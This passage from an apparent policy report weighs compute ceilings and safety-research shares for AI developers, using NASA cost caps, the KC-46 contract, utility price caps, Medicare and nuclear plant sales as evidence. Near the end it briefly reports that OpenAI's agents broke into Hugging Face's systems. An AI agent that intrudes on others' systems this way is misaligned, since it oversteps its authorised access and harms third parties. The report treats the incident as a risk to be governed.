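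Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree more fundamentally about how useful later safety research will be. Gan's main case assumes that better models make capabilities research ten times as productive by the end of the period but don't make safety research any more productive. The AI Futures Project thinks later time is more valuable, partly because smarter AI systems can help with the safety work. By Gan's own formula, the case for spending early could reverse if the productivity of safety research more than roughly tripled over the period. Gan's advice on timing therefore may not hold if AI speeds up both kinds of research equally.

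### How far to trust the numbers

The falls from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 75% from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, and chose σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40%, as in that illustration. Because the model assumes that safety research is effective, it will show that more of it helps. Gan also assumed the starting shares and the way risk rises with capability.

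In the main case, danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. Gan also tested a version in which some danger continues. In that version, a constant safety share with the same limit on lost service left a 99% chance of catastrophe. The comparison between sources of compute is less sensitive to the model's assumptions. Continuing danger raises the threshold from 63.5% to at most 66.2%, and changing the chance of catastrophe at full speed has no effect on it.

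Spillover from safety work into capabilities matters more than most of the other unknowns. Gan asked how much worse a regulator would do by fixing the shares before learning how safety research works. The chance of catastrophe was at most 0.15 percentage points higher than with full information if safety work didn't also advance capabilities, but the difference reached 5.9 points if it might and customers could use all the freed chips. A regulator who knew about the spillover could require more safety research, because capabilities would be arriving sooner and customers would be losing less. This strengthens the case for having auditors measure spillover even under a rule that relies on publication.

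### Other targets and their grounds

Proposed minimum shares are hard to compare because they are fractions of different things. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a broader category than safety research. In November 2026, ptd, a user of the forum LessWrong, proposed in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that 25% of compute go to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the share rising after that. ptd gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 169.

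The last column below gives each share as a fraction of research compute. The figure for ptd's proposal is based on the assumptions that the 25% is a share of all compute and that research of all kinds takes 70% of all compute, as in Dean and Larsen's sample.

| Source | Share for safety | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 (actual) | 6% of research compute | 6% |
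| Gan, constant share | 14.8% of all compute | 23% |
| Bengio and colleagues | A third of research budgets | 33%, if compute follows money |
| ptd | 25% of compute | 36% |
| AI Futures Project | 25% of all compute | 83% |

The AI Futures Project and ptd both ask for a 25% share for safety work, but the AI Futures Project would leave only 5% for capabilities research. ptd doesn't cap capabilities research and admits that the 25% target is far too weak for such advanced models.

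The 25% figure comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs, even at the low end, and 25% is the midpoint. The score of 205 comes from a comparison of disaster damage. ptd puts the cost of the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion. The most damaging AI attack so far is arguably the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd estimates cost $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles with every five points on the index, going from 169 to 205 multiplies it by about 147, and a hack on that scale would cost $440 billion to $880 billion. ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate.

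The nuclear comparison is weak support for a target for safety research spending. Safety spending in a nuclear plant goes largely to equipment that engineers already know how to design, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The closest equivalents in AI are monitors, misuse classifiers and secure computing systems. Safety research is a search for methods that may not exist yet, and the cost of known equipment is a poor guide to how much to spend on that search.

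A plant's safety costs also depend on what regulators demand. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, blames uneven federal regulation for much of the high cost of building American reactors. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $15,700 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with around $900 for a gas plant. If Pielke is right, the 20 to 30% partly reflects the rules nuclear companies had to follow, and doesn't show that those rules were right. The percentage is also a share of construction costs. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, whereas a developer's compute costs continue for as long as it trains and runs models.

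ptd's other argument is stronger. A moderate commitment with a clear trigger is something companies might actually accept, and it could set a precedent for stricter limits. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had neither a schedule nor a trigger, so the safety team couldn't say when the company had broken it. A published score would at least fix the date on which the compute was due.

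## What did cost caps do to publicly procured spacecraft and weapons?

Governments have bought spacecraft and weapons under cost caps for decades, and when a project goes badly, investigators often publish what its managers cut. Two economic theories from the 1990s predict which cuts people will make.

### Why cuts fall on what nobody can specify or measure

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, consider a government that pays a contractor a fixed price for a service. The contract describes the basic service but can't cover everything that might affect its quality. In the model:

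value to the public = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

contractor's cost = C₀ − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the value and cost of the basic service, e is the contractor's effort to save money, and i is its effort to improve quality. The contractor saves c(e), but this reduces quality by b(e). Its improvements add β(i) to quality.

The contractor keeps the savings and doesn't bear the loss in quality, so it cuts costs too much. Suppose it spends $3 million finding ways to shorten a test programme, which saves $5 million but makes the product worth $4 million less to the public. The contractor gains $2 million and the public loses $4 million, a net loss of $2 million. The contractor also does too little to improve quality, because it must bargain with the government for extra payment and gets only half the benefit.

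Government employees need permission to make such cuts, so they are less likely to cut too much, but they also have less reason to look for savings. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to this model, attributes their weak incentives to softer budgets. If so, a cap will change behaviour only when people expect the government to enforce it.

The argument that contractors will cut costs too much fails when the contract can specify quality, when the savings do little harm (as in rubbish collection), or when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues thought the case for using private contractors was fairly clear for weapons, because the buyer can demand a specific level of performance.

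*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, when the employer can measure only some of the results. If the employer rewards those results, the worker shifts attention to them from everything else, even if nobody keeps any savings. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it, and sometimes a flat wage is best. Employers can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. The problem disappears if the employer can measure everything that matters, or if the tasks don't compete for the same person's attention.

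### "Faster, better, cheaper"

In May 1992 NASA's new administrator, Daniel Goldin, asked staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs most of the agency's planetary missions, to work better, faster and cheaper "without compromising safety". NASA would replace a few large spacecraft with many small ones, so that a single failure would cost less. Howard McCurdy, who wrote a history of the programme, counted 16 missions, six of which failed.

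In 2001, after NASA had been using its "faster, better, cheaper" approach for nine years, its inspector general found no written guidance telling managers what the policy meant, according to Nextgov's *Fine-tune 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001). Project managers had to decide for themselves which risks were acceptable.

The early missions went well. Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997 with a small rover, at a development cost of about $200 million in 1999 dollars. NASA then asked the Mars '98 project to build both an orbiter and a lander for slightly less than it had spent on Pathfinder. Both spacecraft failed in late 1999, as did Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that travelled with the lander. Science News' *Reviewers see red over recent Mars programs* puts the losses at $125 million for the orbiter, $165 million for the lander and $29.6 million for the probes.

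**Mars Climate Orbiter** flew into the Martian atmosphere on 23 September. Its builder, Lockheed Martin, had supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) calls this the direct cause but gives equal weight to the failure to catch it. Engineers had not tested the software adequately. The navigation team was understaffed and poorly trained, and it didn't follow up odd readings that the error caused during the flight. It also missed a last chance to correct the course because it hadn't prepared for the manoeuvre.

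Mars Polar Lander went silent on 3 December. The most likely cause is that sensors in its legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, several kilometres above the ground. The software stored that signal, and when it began to check for a landing at 40 metres, it would have treated the signal as proof of touchdown and shut off the engines. A full test might have revealed the fault, but engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly for it and did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

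Staffing was also thin. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the laboratory oversaw the project with about ten people. Many of Lockheed Martin's developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. In many important technical areas, one person did the work and no colleague checked it. After the orbiter failed, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the lander might fail. They identified the false landing signal but accepted Lockheed Martin's description of how the software would handle it.

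Deep Space 2's managers cancelled a planned high-speed impact test of a complete, powered probe, with the approval of senior officials at JPL and NASA. Nobody knows why the probes failed, because they sent no data after launch.

The lander sent nothing during its descent either. To stay within budget, the project paid only for things that would directly help the spacecraft land safely, which a radio link during descent would not have done. JPL's board thought omitting the link was reasonable for the project but wrong for the Mars programme, because engineers designing the next lander couldn't learn what had gone wrong. Like the contractor Hart and colleagues describe, who ignores harm to the public, the managers ignored harm to later missions, even though they had no profit at stake.

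### Too little money, or too much ambition?

A panel led by Thomas Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive, compared the costs of Pathfinder and Mars '98. The table shows the panel's figures from NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), in millions of 1999 dollars, excluding launch and operations.

| Development cost | Pathfinder | Mars '98 (two spacecraft) |
|---|---|---|
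| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparation for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Science and instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | – |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Mars '98 spent more than twice as much on science as Pathfinder did and about half as much on management and mission engineering. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument would predict this, since people outside a project can easily count its instruments, but few of them can tell whether it has enough engineers checking each other's work.

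The panel concluded that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30%. It therefore needed at least $244 million if the 30% is a share of its actual budget, or at least $269 million if it is a share of what the budget should have been. Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired the House subcommittee on space, was unconvinced and called more money "the easy way out", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

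In the panel's explanation, the budget was one of four fixed constraints. NASA had fixed it along with the rocket and the scientific goals, and the planets' positions fixed the launch date, because the chance to fly to Mars lasts about a month and comes only every 26 months. With all four fixed, a project can only use up its safety margins and then take more risk. Deep Space 1, a technology mission from the same period, also had thin margins, but it succeeded after NASA let its managers delay the launch by several months and drop some requirements.

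Young's panel also blamed a shortage of experienced managers. Within three years, JPL had gone from running one to four projects at a time to running 10 to 15. Communication between JPL and NASA headquarters was also poor. JPL's managers believed NASA would not increase the budget, so they presented the project positively and did not fully report its risks. Headquarters took this to mean that JPL agreed the plan was feasible, and nobody found out whether the cap was really fixed.

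David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, compared a larger group of missions. He scored each spacecraft's complexity from its design features and plotted the scores against cost and development time. Failures were concentrated among spacecraft that had little time or money for their complexity. Cheap spacecraft could still succeed if they were simple, which suggests that a low budget is less dangerous than a design too ambitious for its budget.

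Bearden also applied his index to the Mars Exploration Rovers, using a low estimate of $480 million for development. The Space Review reports that he judged the project "very fast" but adequately funded, and that similar missions had mostly succeeded. Both rovers landed safely in January 2004 and worked for years longer than planned. These two successes support his method, but only weakly.

In *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), of Northrop Grumman and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, called his study a pioneering effort but said Goddard's experience pointed to different conclusions. There were also few failures to learn from, and badly managed projects may be both underfunded and careless.

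Tony Spear, who had managed Pathfinder, reached a similar conclusion to Bearden's after interviewing people across NASA and industry. He wrote in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* that the first missions fitted their caps fairly well, but that NASA made the caps too tight for some later ones while their requirements grew. He thought NASA should either let a project team work out what a mission needs before setting its cap, or set the cap first and let the team choose what to build, as it had on Pathfinder. Spear was judging a policy that had made his own mission famous, but Young's panel, which had no such stake, also attributed Pathfinder's success partly to its adequate margins.

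### Dropping instruments and holding reserves

Removing functions to stay within a budget (descoping) works only if managers do it early enough to save money. They also need reserves, because designs almost always grow. The Aerospace Corporation (2008) found that the mass of ten spacecraft grew by 43% on average during development, while projects typically allowed for 30%. Mars Polar Lander had a margin of 15% at its preliminary design review, and JPL's board thought it should have had at least 25%.

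Heavier and more complex spacecraft cost more too. An early estimate for STEREO, a pair of satellites that observe the Sun, was $299 million, including a 20% reserve. The final cost was $551 million.

In NASA's Discovery programme of planetary missions, scientists propose complete missions and compete for funding under a cost cap. By 2022 the cap was about $500 million for costs up to the start of operations, according to the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Low-Cost Science Mission Concepts for Mars Exploration*. NASA's recent calls for proposals have also required teams to hold at least 25% in reserve.

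Dawn, a Discovery mission, lost two of its planned instruments before launch, a magnetometer and a laser altimeter. It still went over budget, and NASA cancelled it in March 2006, then reinstated it within weeks. Dawn went on to orbit Vesta and Ceres, two large bodies in the asteroid belt, but its scientists lost some of the measurements they had wanted.

InSight, a later Discovery lander, was due to leave for Mars in 2016 when its main instrument developed a leak. NASA waited 26 months for the next launch opportunity and let the cost rise from about $675 million to $829 million. The lander worked. In 2000 Young's panel had urged NASA never to launch a mission that wasn't ready, and NASA had to exceed InSight's budget to follow that advice.

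The James Webb Space Telescope was a far larger project. In 2011, after a House committee proposed cancelling it, Congress capped its development cost at $8 billion. By 2018 NASA needed about $8.8 billion. Young led this project's review too, and his board found that avoidable human errors, such as cleaning valves with the wrong solvent and fastening a cover badly, had added about $600 million in costs and a year and a half of delay. Congress raised the cap to $8.8 billion. The telescope launched in December 2021 and worked.

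The Webb cap forced NASA to return to Congress and explain itself, but it didn't stop the spending. By 2018 the government had already spent most of the money, and cancelling the project would have left it without a telescope. Engineers had time to fix their mistakes because Congress raised the cap. A firmer cap might have saved money, or it might have led to another failure like Mars '98.

In *Space Exploration on a Budget Balances Risk and Innovation*, Bearden criticises NASA for putting the same unreasonable pressure on all its missions instead of deciding which matter most and funding those properly. Trimming every budget a little lets officials avoid the political pain of cancelling a mission, at least for a while.

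### The KC-46 tanker

A fixed-price development contract goes further than a cap, because the company promises to deliver a working product and pays for any overrun itself. In 2011 the US Air Force signed one with Boeing for the KC-46, an aerial refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. The contract limited the government's liability for development to $4.9 billion unless the government changed its requirements. Boeing has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the programme.

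The contract protected taxpayers from most of the overrun. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the expected cost of the whole programme had fallen from about $52 billion to $43 billion by 2019. This was partly because the Air Force had hardly changed its requirements.

The Air Force still suffered delays and defects. Boeing was supposed to have 18 tankers ready by August 2017 but delivered the first in January 2019. The crew member who guides the refuelling boom watches it through cameras, and in some light the picture was so poor that the boom could scrape the aircraft being refuelled without anyone noticing. Boeing agreed in 2020 to replace the camera system at its own expense. The replacement was due in 2023 but slipped to 2027. The Air Force accepted tankers with the original system in the meantime because its older tankers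 were wearing out.

The boom was also too stiff for the A-10, a light, slow attack aircraft. Boeing had met the standard in the contract, so the Air Force had to pay for the redesign. Hart and colleagues expected performance requirements to protect weapons buyers, but this requirement was wrong.

Auditors blamed the government as well as Boeing. In 2021 the Defense Department's inspector general found that Air Force officials had not managed the boom's development and testing effectively and estimated that the redesign would cost about $100 million. In January 2022 GAO warned that the Air Force had not properly checked whether the technology in the new camera system was mature. The fixed price had moved the financial risk to Boeing, but the Air Force still needed people who could judge the work. Boeing could absorb losses that would have bankrupted a smaller company, and its executives have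 since become much warier of fixed-price contracts.

### What capped missions achieved

Young's panel wanted NASA to keep "faster, better, cheaper" because it thought no other approach would let the agency meet its goals at a price it could afford. It also found that new technology had not caused any of the failures it studied. JPL's board also warned against rejecting everything the failed projects had done to save money.

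The successes were considerable. Pathfinder tested a new landing method that used airbags, and Deep Space 1 tested 12 new technologies, including ion propulsion. Spear's favourite example is Lunar Prospector, a very simple spacecraft that made important measurements of the Moon. He uses it to reject the common saying that a project can be only two of faster, better and cheaper.

A programme of cheap missions can also afford some failures. If each of the 16 missions had cost $200 million, about what Pathfinder cost to develop, the total would have been $320 million for each of the ten successes. Cassini, a traditional mission to Saturn, cost more than $3 billion. This comparison is biased towards the cheap missions, because Cassini carried many more instruments and worked in orbit for 13 years.

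The value of small missions is still in dispute. A Mars working group cited by the Keck Institute thought spacecraft costing $100 million to $300 million would give the most science for the money. Universe Today, discussing a study of scientific output by Koeppel and Dreier, argues that large missions have produced the most comprehensive breakthroughs so far. Both could be true, since only some questions need a large instrument.

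NASA now sorts its payloads into four classes by how much risk it will accept, which gives managers some of the guidance they lacked in the 1990s. Webb was in class A, and ESCAPADE, a pair of small Mars orbiters, is in class D.

### What carries over to AI

A developer under a compute ceiling has the same incentive as Hart and colleagues' contractor. If it shortens its safety tests, it can use the freed chips for research or customers, while other people bear much of the harm from an unsafe model. Hart and colleagues note that a regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract. If a rule requires testing but can't define good testing, developers may therefore run tests that satisfy its wording and little else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies too, because companies can compare their models' abilities on public tests far more easily than they can measure safety.

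Mars '98 became dangerous when its budget, deadline and goals were all fixed. A compute ceiling is like fixing only the budget, so a developer can still build a less capable model or release it later, as the managers of Deep Space 1 did. But if rivals face no ceiling, the developer has to match their release dates and capabilities too, and safety margins are the easiest thing left to cut.

A compute ceiling is also less harmful to safety than a spending ceiling in one respect, because it leaves staff in place. The orbiter and the lander failed largely because too few people had too little time to check each other's work, and a spending ceiling could leave an AI company similarly short of people and time. A compute ceiling may even free some staff for safety work, as Anthropic's delay did in late 2026, though this helps reviews and security more than research that needs many chips.

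The practice of holding reserves should carry over fairly directly to AI training. Just as BigScience kept spare machines for BLOOM, a developer under a ceiling could hold back compute for safety problems that appear late in development, and release it for other work only after testing. Mars Polar Lander's missing radio link suggests that developers should keep detailed records of what AI agents do, even when they don't help the current project, because such records help people understand a failure and prevent the next one.

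The case for accepting failures applies poorly to AI. When a cheap Mars probe crashes, NASA loses money and some science, but nobody is hurt. An AI system that fails can harm people who had no say in the risk, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. AI developers can correct many faults after release, which NASA usually can't do with a spacecraft after launch. But developers can't recall a model once they have published its parameters or someone has stolen them.

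## What did price caps and fixed payments do to safety and research in regulated industries?

Spacecraft projects are few and differ widely, so it is hard to tell how much a cost cap contributed to any single failure. Utilities and hospitals offer larger samples because governments have fixed what hundreds of them may charge. Researchers have tracked what happened to outages, accidents, deaths and research budgets.

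### How a price cap works

From 1984 Britain sold its state telephone, gas, water and electricity companies to private investors. Many of them were monopolies, because it rarely makes sense to build two sets of power lines to the same street, so the government needed a way to limit prices. American regulators usually let a utility charge enough to cover its costs plus a reasonable profit. That gave utilities little reason to economise and some reason to build more than customers needed. Britain instead adopted a formula that the economist Stephen Littlechild had proposed in 1983:

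highest price next year = highest price this year × (1 + RPI − X)

RPI is retail price inflation, and the regulator sets X, usually for five years, to reflect expected gains in productivity. With inflation at 3% and X at 2%, a price of £100 can rise to at most £101. A company that cuts its costs faster than the regulator expected keeps the extra money until the next review, when the regulator brings prices closer to actual costs.

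The consultancy Castalia (2012) reports that research overwhelmingly finds that price caps lower costs. Its report appears on the website of Vector, a New Zealand network company with a stake in how regulators set prices, but few economists would dispute that finding.

Under a five-year price cap, a company that cuts its annual costs by £1 million gains £5 million if it makes the cut at the start, but only £1 million if it waits until the last year. Companies therefore have most reason to cut early in the period. In 2001 the Australian state of Victoria responded by letting electricity distributors keep part of their savings into the next period. A regulator who lowered a compute ceiling as algorithms improved could run into a similar problem. If each developer's new ceiling depended on how efficient that developer had become, developers would have a reason to hide improvements until after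 the review.

A price cap resembles a spending ceiling because money for maintenance, safety or research has to come out of a limited sum. But a price cap only limits what a company charges, so the company can still overspend at its owners' expense. A utility can also pay out its savings as profit, whereas a developer under a compute ceiling would probably use any saved compute to build a better model. And a utility's customers, unlike an AI developer's, usually can't leave when service gets worse.

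Companies also responded to the way regulators treated different kinds of spending. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used to examine capital spending (on new equipment) separately from operating costs such as repairs. For 2005 to 2010, all 14 electricity distributors asked for large increases in capital spending, forecasting a total 49% higher than they had spent in the previous period. Ofgem worried that they were buying equipment to make their operating costs look low. From 2010 it set one allowance for both kinds of spending. In Australia, the regulator gave up a plan to reward savings on capital because it couldn't tell a real saving from a postponed project. A compute regulator would face the same difficulty with a developer that said it had found a cheaper way to test its models.

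### Research after privatisation

A company under pressure to save money can cut research with little immediate harm, because the loss may not show for years. Jamasb and Pollitt (2015), in *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D*, describe a steep fall in research spending by Britain's main generation and transmission companies after the government began to break up and sell the industry in 1990. They also cite figures for electricity research across the European Union, in millions of 2004 euros:

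| Who paid for the research | 1985 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity companies | 3,774 | 1,063 | −72% |
| National governments | 4,692 | 1,916 | −59% |
| European Union | 557 | 425 | −24% |
| Equipment manufacturers | About 7,900 | About 7,900 | None |

Price caps can't explain all of the fall in research spending. In Britain they applied to the networks, while power stations had to compete with one another. The British government's energy research was already shrinking by 1980, and the end of large-scale nuclear research accounts for much of the later fall. Jamasb and Pollitt also cite research on 70 generating companies in 15 countries, in which the introduction of a competitive wholesale market was associated with the largest drop in research spending. The caps, the competition and the change of ownership came so close together that national trends can't separate their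 effects.

In a study of the link between price caps and research at British utilities, the economics consultancy Oxera (2018) reported that for most of the first 20 years after privatisation, energy networks directed their innovation mainly at reducing operating costs. One would expect this from a company that keeps its savings for only a few years.

The recovery has a clearer cause. Jamasb and Pollitt attribute it directly to the regulator, Ofgem. In 2005 Ofgem created the Innovation Funding Incentive, which let electricity distributors recover from customers up to 90% of their spending on innovation, up to a limit of 1% of turnover. In 2010 the Low Carbon Networks Fund added up to £500 million over five years for trials of new technology and ways of running the network. It raised annual support about fivefold, which implies earlier support of around £20 million a year. Jamasb and Pollitt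 expected the new fund to take distributors' spending far above its level before privatisation.

Jamasb and Pollitt are less sure what the new research funding achieved. Much of it paid for distributors to test equipment that manufacturers had already developed and owned. The companies that succeeded the state electricity industry had almost stopped producing patents, and the new money didn't change that. Their research had moved towards products close to market. Jamasb and Pollitt think this made each pound of research more productive, but they want governments to support the basic research that companies neglect. They also warn that a sudden increase in funding may achieve little for some years, because a company first has to rebuild its ability to do research.

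The fall in spending probably did less damage to innovation than the figures suggest. Electricity patents didn't noticeably shrink as a share of all British patents after privatisation, and the large international equipment manufacturers were patenting more. Jamasb and Pollitt's earlier paper, *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, also found signs that research had become more productive. AI developers have no close equivalent to those manufacturers. Outside researchers could take over some safety work, but only if developers gave them access to the latest models and enough compute to study them.

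The British allowance also suggests a middle course between counting all safety compute under a ceiling and exempting it, which is to count a tenth of it. A developer that used ten units of compute for safety would then give up one unit elsewhere, which would discourage waste with little effect on useful safety work.

### Outages under price caps

Regulators measure an electricity network's reliability mainly by how often the average customer loses power and for how many minutes a year. Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka (2010) compared these measures at 78 US utilities between 1993 and 1999. Some were under incentive regulation, a family of rules that includes price caps and lets companies keep some of what they save. Their customers had significantly longer outages than other utilities' customers, but not clearly more frequent ones. Strict quality standards offset the increase in length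 where regulators had set them.

Price caps would plausibly affect the length of outages before their frequency, because frequency depends heavily on the weather and on equipment that lasts for decades, while the speed of repairs depends on crews that a company can cut within a year. *Incentives to Quality and Investment* (Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi) notes that Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found a link between maintenance spending and how long outages last. The consultancy CEG (2012) likewise concluded from European and American experience that price caps had mainly made outages longer. But states chose which utilities to put under incentive regulation, and those utilities may have differed in other ways, so the American comparison can't establish that the caps caused the longer outages.

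Not every price cap had this effect. British electricity distributors became considerably more reliable in the 1990s, when the regulator monitored their service but set no financial penalties or rewards for it. Those began in April 2002, and the number of interruptions fell by 16% over the next three years. In Victoria, the average time without power also fell from 1996, five years before distributors there faced penalties. A newly privatised network may be able to save money by reducing waste before it has to reduce repairs.

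The British penalties were large enough to matter. By the late 2000s, about 3% of a distributor's revenue depended on its reliability. Between 2005 and 2009, one distributor earned an extra £30 million by beating its targets, and another paid nearly £12 million for missing them.

In Italy, the regulator calculates the payment for each district from what customers said in a survey that they would pay to avoid an outage:

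payment = minutes better than target × (€0.18 × H + €0.36 × B)

H and B are the average power, in kilowatts, used by households and by other customers. The payment becomes a penalty if outages last longer than the target. In a district where H and B are both 20,000, every extra minute without power costs the company €10,800.

Cambini and colleagues studied how the largest Italian distributor, Enel Distribuzione, responded to rewards and penalties in its 115 local zones from 2004 to 2009. Past payments helped to predict later investment, but investment didn't help to predict payments. This supports the idea that the incentives drove the spending, though a test based on timing can't rule out a third factor behind both. Penalties had the strongest effect in the zones with the worst service. Rewards increased investment only in the best zones, and neither had a detectable effect in zones with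 average service. Penalties therefore look like the better tool for a regulator most worried about the worst performers.

Estimates of how much quality rules help vary widely. *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a student paper by Malla, covers 62 US utilities from 1998 to 2011. Customers of utilities with enforceable standards lost power for an average of 108 minutes a year, 25% less than the 144 minutes elsewhere. After controlling for factors such as customer density and how many lines ran underground, Malla estimated that the standards reduced outage time by just under 4% and found no significant effect on the number of outages.

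*Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) found far larger effects among 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, outages became 40% shorter and 45% less frequent on average. Regulators often introduce such incentives because service is already poor. The study's statistical method tries to correct for this, so it comes closer than Malla's to measuring cause and effect. Distributors with very unreliable networks also have more room to improve.

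### Medicare's fixed payment per case

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, originally reimbursed hospitals for what they spent on each patient. In October 1983 it began paying a fixed amount per case, based mainly on the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital receives $5,000 for a pneumonia patient who costs $500 a day. It breaks even if the patient stays ten days and makes $1,000 if the patient stays eight. Many doctors feared that hospitals would send patients home "quicker and sicker".

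The research organisation RAND tested this in an evaluation, published in 1990, that compared the records of about 14,000 Medicare patients treated in 1981–82 or 1985–86 for heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia, stroke or a broken hip. The average hospital stay was 24% shorter in the later period.

| Outcome | 1981–82 | 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Died within 30 days of admission | 16.5% | 15.4% |
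| Died within 180 days of admission | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Unstable when sent home, among patients sent home | 10% | 15% |

The fall in hospital deaths is misleading, because patients who left earlier had less time to die there. The 30-day and 180-day figures avoid this problem, and RAND adjusted them for how ill patients were on arrival. They show no sign that the new payments led to more deaths overall. Doctors who reviewed a smaller sample of the records also judged that far fewer patients had received poor care in the later period.

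The rise in unstable discharges is more worrying. These patients left hospital with a serious unresolved problem, such as a fever. Within 90 days, 16% of them had died, compared with 10% of the others. If leaving too early caused that entire difference, the extra 5% of patients sent home unstable would have raised deaths among everyone sent home by only 0.3 percentage points. Better medical treatment over the same four years could easily have hidden an increase that small.

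RAND's evaluation compares hospital care before and after Medicare changed its payments. The change took effect across nearly the whole country within about a year, which left no good comparison group of hospitals under the old system. RAND found that care inside hospitals had begun to improve before 1983 and kept improving afterwards. Nobody can tell from these data whether deaths would have fallen further under the old payments.

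The harm appeared after discharge, when the hospital no longer paid for it. If a patient deteriorated on the ward, the hospital had to cover the bed and staff time from its fixed payment, but it bore few of the costs if this happened at home, and Medicare usually paid for a readmission as a new case. Since 2012 Medicare has reduced its payments to hospitals with too many readmissions.

### Nuclear plants that had to earn their keep

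American nuclear power offers the best evidence that pressure to cut costs doesn't always make an industry less safe. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Regulated utilities could usually pass their costs on to customers, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices and kept any savings. Some policymakers therefore feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

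*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at reactors they kept. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all reactors, such as better equipment or stricter national rules, and lasting differences between the two groups. The result still depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend if no reactors had been sold.

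After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of a malfunction) than expected from the comparison. The safety regulator took fewer serious enforcement actions against them, and workers received less radiation. Hausman notes that such events are rare, which makes the size of the improvement uncertain. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sold reactors also produced more electricity, an increase of about 10 percentage points.

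Hausman argues that outages became more expensive for plant owners. Because a nuclear plant is cheap to run, its owner loses most of the price of any electricity it fails to sell. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If the market price is $20 per megawatt-hour above its running cost, each day of shutdown costs the owner $480,000, before any repairs, so good maintenance can quickly pay for itself. A regulated utility lost much less from a shutdown because its prices followed its costs.

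Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned reactor shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. This undermines the claim that the sales made reactors safer, but it doesn't support the original fear that they would make reactors more dangerous.

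Neither analysis can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, because none occurred. Hausman also says the result might not hold if safety regulation were weaker or a plant were close to retirement. Regulation matters because a nuclear company isn't liable for the full cost of a disaster, so its own losses don't give it enough reason to prevent one, and the threat of a long shutdown depends partly on a regulator with the power to order it. The owner of a plant close to retirement has few future profits to protect and may decide that a repair isn't worth the money.

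### Who pays when something goes wrong

Quality and safety held up best where failure was expensive for the organisation or where a regulator enforced a standard. Where neither was true, managers tended to make cuts whose consequences would fall on others, much as Hart and colleagues' theory of incomplete contracts predicts.

| Case | Cost of failure to the organisation | Enforced standard | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
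|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity distributors without strict quality standards | Low | No | Longer outages | Association |
| US electricity distributors with strict quality standards | Higher, where standards carry penalties | Yes | Standards offset the increase | Association |
| British electricity research | Low in the short term | None; protected allowance from 2005 | Steep fall, then recovery among distributors | Association for the fall; stronger for the recovery |
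| Medicare patients after discharge | Low | Weak | More patients sent home unstable, but no measured rise in deaths | Before-and-after comparison |
| US nuclear plants after sale | High | Yes | No measured decline in safety | Closest to causal, but disputed |

The pattern has exceptions, such as the British and Victorian networks that improved before they faced any penalties. The nuclear plants had both costly failures and a strict regulator, so we can't tell from Hausman's comparison whether either would have been enough alone.

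Under a ceiling, an AI developer's incentive to prevent a failure would depend on how much of the harm it bears. If its service goes down, it loses sales immediately, so it will probably protect reliability without a regulator's help. When its agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim bears much of the damage, although the developer may lose weeks of research to a pause. The loss of control that most advocates of ceilings fear could do more harm than any company could pay for. The reassuring result from nuclear power therefore applies least to loss of control, unless officials have the power to block unsafe models, as Amodei proposes.

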